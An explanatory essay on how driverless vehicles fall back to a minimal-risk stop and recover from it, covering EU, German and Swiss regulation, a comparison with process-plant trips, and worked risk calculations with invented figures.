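EU law seems less strict than ISO 23793-1, which always requires human interaction before a vehicle resumes operation. The 2022 regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, requires confirmation by self-checks "or/and" an operator, which seems to let a car resume operation with no person involved. The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 but left this clause unchanged.

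After an accident, the EU requires confirmation that the vehicle is in a "safe operational state", and self-checks may again be enough. But a car could pass such checks with someone trapped underneath it, as the Cruise car might have done.

The EU regulation also lets a manufacturer provide for manual driving after a minimal-risk stop. Unless the vehicle is also designed for ordinary manual driving, its speed must not exceed 6 km/h. The driver may operate it by remote control while walking no more than 10 metres away. At 6 km/h, a car takes 30 seconds to reach a lay-by 50 metres away and 10 minutes to reach an exit a kilometre away.

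The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the German road traffic act, now covers driverless vehicles and divides the decision about how to proceed between the car and a human *technical supervisor*. If a car can get past a broken-down lorry only by crossing a solid line, it must stop, suggest a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if it does not endanger traffic. If the supervisor proposes a manoeuvre instead, the car must check it and refuse if it would endanger anyone. The supervisor must contact the passengers immediately whenever the car enters a minimal-risk condition (MRC).

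This arrangement lets the car and the supervisor catch each other's mistakes, but it can also leave the car stuck. Smith suggested that something like this might explain the traffic jams during the San Francisco blackout, if the cars had rejected everything remote staff recommended. Waymo instead blamed a backlog of requests. Either way, a design in which both sides can refuse needs a way to resolve disagreements, such as sending someone to the car.

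ASTRA, the Swiss federal roads office, explains in *Erlaeuterungen VAF* that Switzerland also requires an operator to supervise driverless vehicles. Kröger and Brettin write that the operator reviews the manoeuvres the car proposes, but that only a driver at the scene may move the car if its automation cannot. Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Verordnung über das automatisierte Fahren* (2024), the ordinance on automated driving, requires a special inspection of a driverless car after a safety-critical incident linked to its automation. Switzerland can also suspend its recognition of a vehicle's approval if repeated unusual manoeuvres seriously obstruct traffic.

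### Comparison with a plant trip

In a process plant, a shutdown valve usually stays closed after a trip until a person resets it, even if the pressure has returned to normal. HSE's advice against trips that reset themselves supports this practice. A normal reading may only mean that the trip is working. If a faulty controller caused the overpressure, the pressure falls because the valve has closed, and it will rise again when the valve reopens.

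The same can happen in a car. If its computer overheats on the motorway, the car may stop on the shoulder, pass its self-check once the computer has cooled, drive off and overheat again. The self-check shows that the computer has cooled, but not that the cause of the overheating is gone. If a car may leave the fallback state on its own, its designer can at least require a person's approval when the same fault stops it a second time.

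However, a plant that has reached a safe state can usually wait for an engineer, and the delay mainly means lost production. A car stopped in a live lane remains in danger for as long as the check takes. Its designer has to weigh that danger against the risk of releasing a car that is still faulty.

### Adding up the risk

Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, propose a hierarchy of MRCs for different kinds of degradation. As Kröger and Brettin summarise their argument, judging whether an MRC is acceptable means considering how often vehicles stop, how risky the stopping place is and how quickly someone resolves the stop. Extending the earlier formula for a single stop to include recovery and the number of stops gives the risk of the whole fallback:

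*risk = number of fallbacks × (risk of the manoeuvre + risk per minute in the state × minutes there + risk of recovery)*

The following example uses invented figures and measures risk as the expected number of serious accidents. A car standing in a lane has a risk of 0.0001 per minute, and a car on the shoulder has a risk of 0.00001 per minute. Reaching the shoulder adds 0.0005. If recovery is equally risky from both places, the shoulder is better once the wait exceeds

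*0.0005 / (0.0001 − 0.00001) ≈ 5.6 minutes*

For a 40-minute wait, the total risk is 0.004 in the lane and 0.0009 on the shoulder, so the lane is more than four times as dangerous. If rejoining traffic from the shoulder adds a risk of 0.0002, the break-even wait rises to 7.8 minutes.

The designer should use the average wait, even if most waits are much shorter. Suppose nine stops in ten last 3 minutes and the tenth lasts an hour. The lane is better for a 3-minute wait, but the average is 8.7 minutes, so a car that can't predict its own wait should choose the shoulder. Using the average works only while the risk per minute stays constant. If the battery runs down and the hazard lights go out, long waits add even more risk.

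The formula also helps show where improvements would matter most. The table assumes a fleet that makes 1,000 stops a year, each lasting 40 minutes, with a recovery risk of 0.0001 per stop.

| Change | Accidents a year if cars stop in the lane | Accidents a year if cars stop on the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Half as many stops | 2.05 | 0.5 |
| Half the waiting time | 2.1 | 0.8 |
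| Half the added risk of reaching the shoulder | 4.1 | 0.75 |
| Half the recovery risk | 4.05 | 0.95 |

If the cars stop in the lane, sending help faster is almost as useful as preventing stops. If they stop on the shoulder, making the lane change safer helps slightly more than halving the wait for help. In a process plant, recovery may be the largest part of the total risk, because a shut-down plant can be fairly safe until staff restart it.

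The same approach can help decide whether a self-check or a person should end the stop. Suppose a self-check takes 1 minute and wrongly releases a faulty car in 2% of stops, while a person takes 10 minutes and makes this mistake in 0.5%. Suppose also that driving on with the fault causes a serious accident 1 time in 50.

| Where the car stands | Risk with a self-check | Risk with a check by a person |
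|---|---|---|
| Lane | 0.0005 | 0.0011 |
| Shoulder | 0.00041 | 0.0002 |

On these figures, the self-check is better in a lane, but a person is better once the car is on the shoulder. A rule could therefore let a self-check authorise a short move to the shoulder, where the car would wait for a person. The rule would not allow this after a collision, because someone might be trapped under the car.

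### How readily to trigger the fallback

The number of fallbacks depends partly on how much evidence of danger the system needs before it stops. Requiring too little evidence causes many needless stops, each with its own risk, while requiring too much keeps the system running through real dangers.

In another invented example, a fleet meets 100 real dangers a year. Each danger the system misses carries a 5% chance of a serious accident. Each stop carries a risk of 0.001, the same as the 40-minute shoulder stop above.

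| Trigger | Real dangers caught | Stops a year | Accidents from stopping | Accidents from missed dangers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sensitive | 99 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.05 | 10.05 |
| Moderate | 95 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Lax | 60 | 100 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 |

The very sensitive trigger misses only one danger but causes the most accidents. With these figures, the system should stop when the chance of a real danger exceeds 0.001 / 0.05, or 2%. If the car has to stop in the lane and wait for 40 minutes, the risk of stopping is 0.0041, so the threshold rises to about 8%. A doubtful sensor reading might therefore justify stopping where there is a wide shoulder but not on a bridge without one.

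The threshold also depends on how many other vehicles are waiting for help, because a backlog like the one in San Francisco makes each stop longer and therefore riskier.

Companies may relax the trigger too far because they notice every needless stop but usually notice a missed danger only when it causes harm or a near miss. To find out what a laxer trigger would miss, they can run the old one silently alongside the new one and review the cases in which only the old one would have stopped the car.

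### The evidence a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer needs evidence for each part of the formula, as well as for what happens when many units stop together.

| Evidence | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-injection tests | Results of deliberately causing faults before and during the fallback, and during recovery | The tests end when the vehicle stops |
| Stop rates by cause | Stops per 1,000 hours, with the reason and place for each | A large share of stops with an unknown cause |
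| Time to recovery | Every wait, from the stop until the vehicle is back in service or removed | An average without the longest waits |
| Many units stopping at once | Simulations and drills with a shared fault and too few staff | Results for one vehicle multiplied by the size of the fleet |

In a fault-injection test, engineers might disconnect a sensor, cut a power supply or interrupt the radio link. They can use the paths of a scenario tree as a list of tests, including paths in which a second thing goes wrong. Even if a system passes all of 300 independent tests, its true failure rate could be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 times takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and the result covers only the kinds of fault tested.

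Stop rates need to be broken down by cause because a few stops can account for most of the risk. Suppose 90 of a fleet's 100 stops are lost connections that each leave a car at the roadside for 2 minutes, and the other 10 are power failures that each leave a car in a motorway lane for an hour. With the risks per minute used above, the power failures account for 97% of the risk while the cars stand still. A company that halved its lost connections would report 45% fewer stops but barely reduce that risk.

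European vehicles must record the reason, place and time of each minimal-risk manoeuvre, so manufacturers should be able to provide this breakdown. The reviewer should also ask about near misses during the manoeuvre. SAE points out that the UN's draft text does not require manufacturers to report conflicts on the way to a stop if the vehicle still reaches its mitigated risk condition.

Recovery times may be harder to obtain. The EU's list of events to record includes reaching an MRC but has no separate entry for leaving it, so an investigator may have to infer the end of the stop from when the automation restarted or an operator intervened. German law requires vehicle owners to store the times when a supervisor approved alternative manoeuvres and data on connection quality. The reviewer should also ask how many cars stopped again soon after release, since a high number suggests that the checks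 are failing to catch faults.

The formula can't predict the risk from a mass stoppage using records of single stops, because the waiting time grows with the number of stopped vehicles. Suppose a city has 10 recovery crews, each of which needs 30 minutes per car. If 100 cars break down on different days, each waits 30 minutes. If they all break down at once, the average wait is 165 minutes, which makes the total risk from waiting 5.5 times as high. The risk could be higher still because, as Kröger and Brettin note, the shoulder may not have room for several vehicles, and some would have to stand in the lane.

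A drill should therefore test the recovery crews and the remote staff as well as the vehicles. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, and blocked roads. They want developers to write these plans with regulators, especially local officials. Smith thinks these officials are often among the best informed but have the least power.
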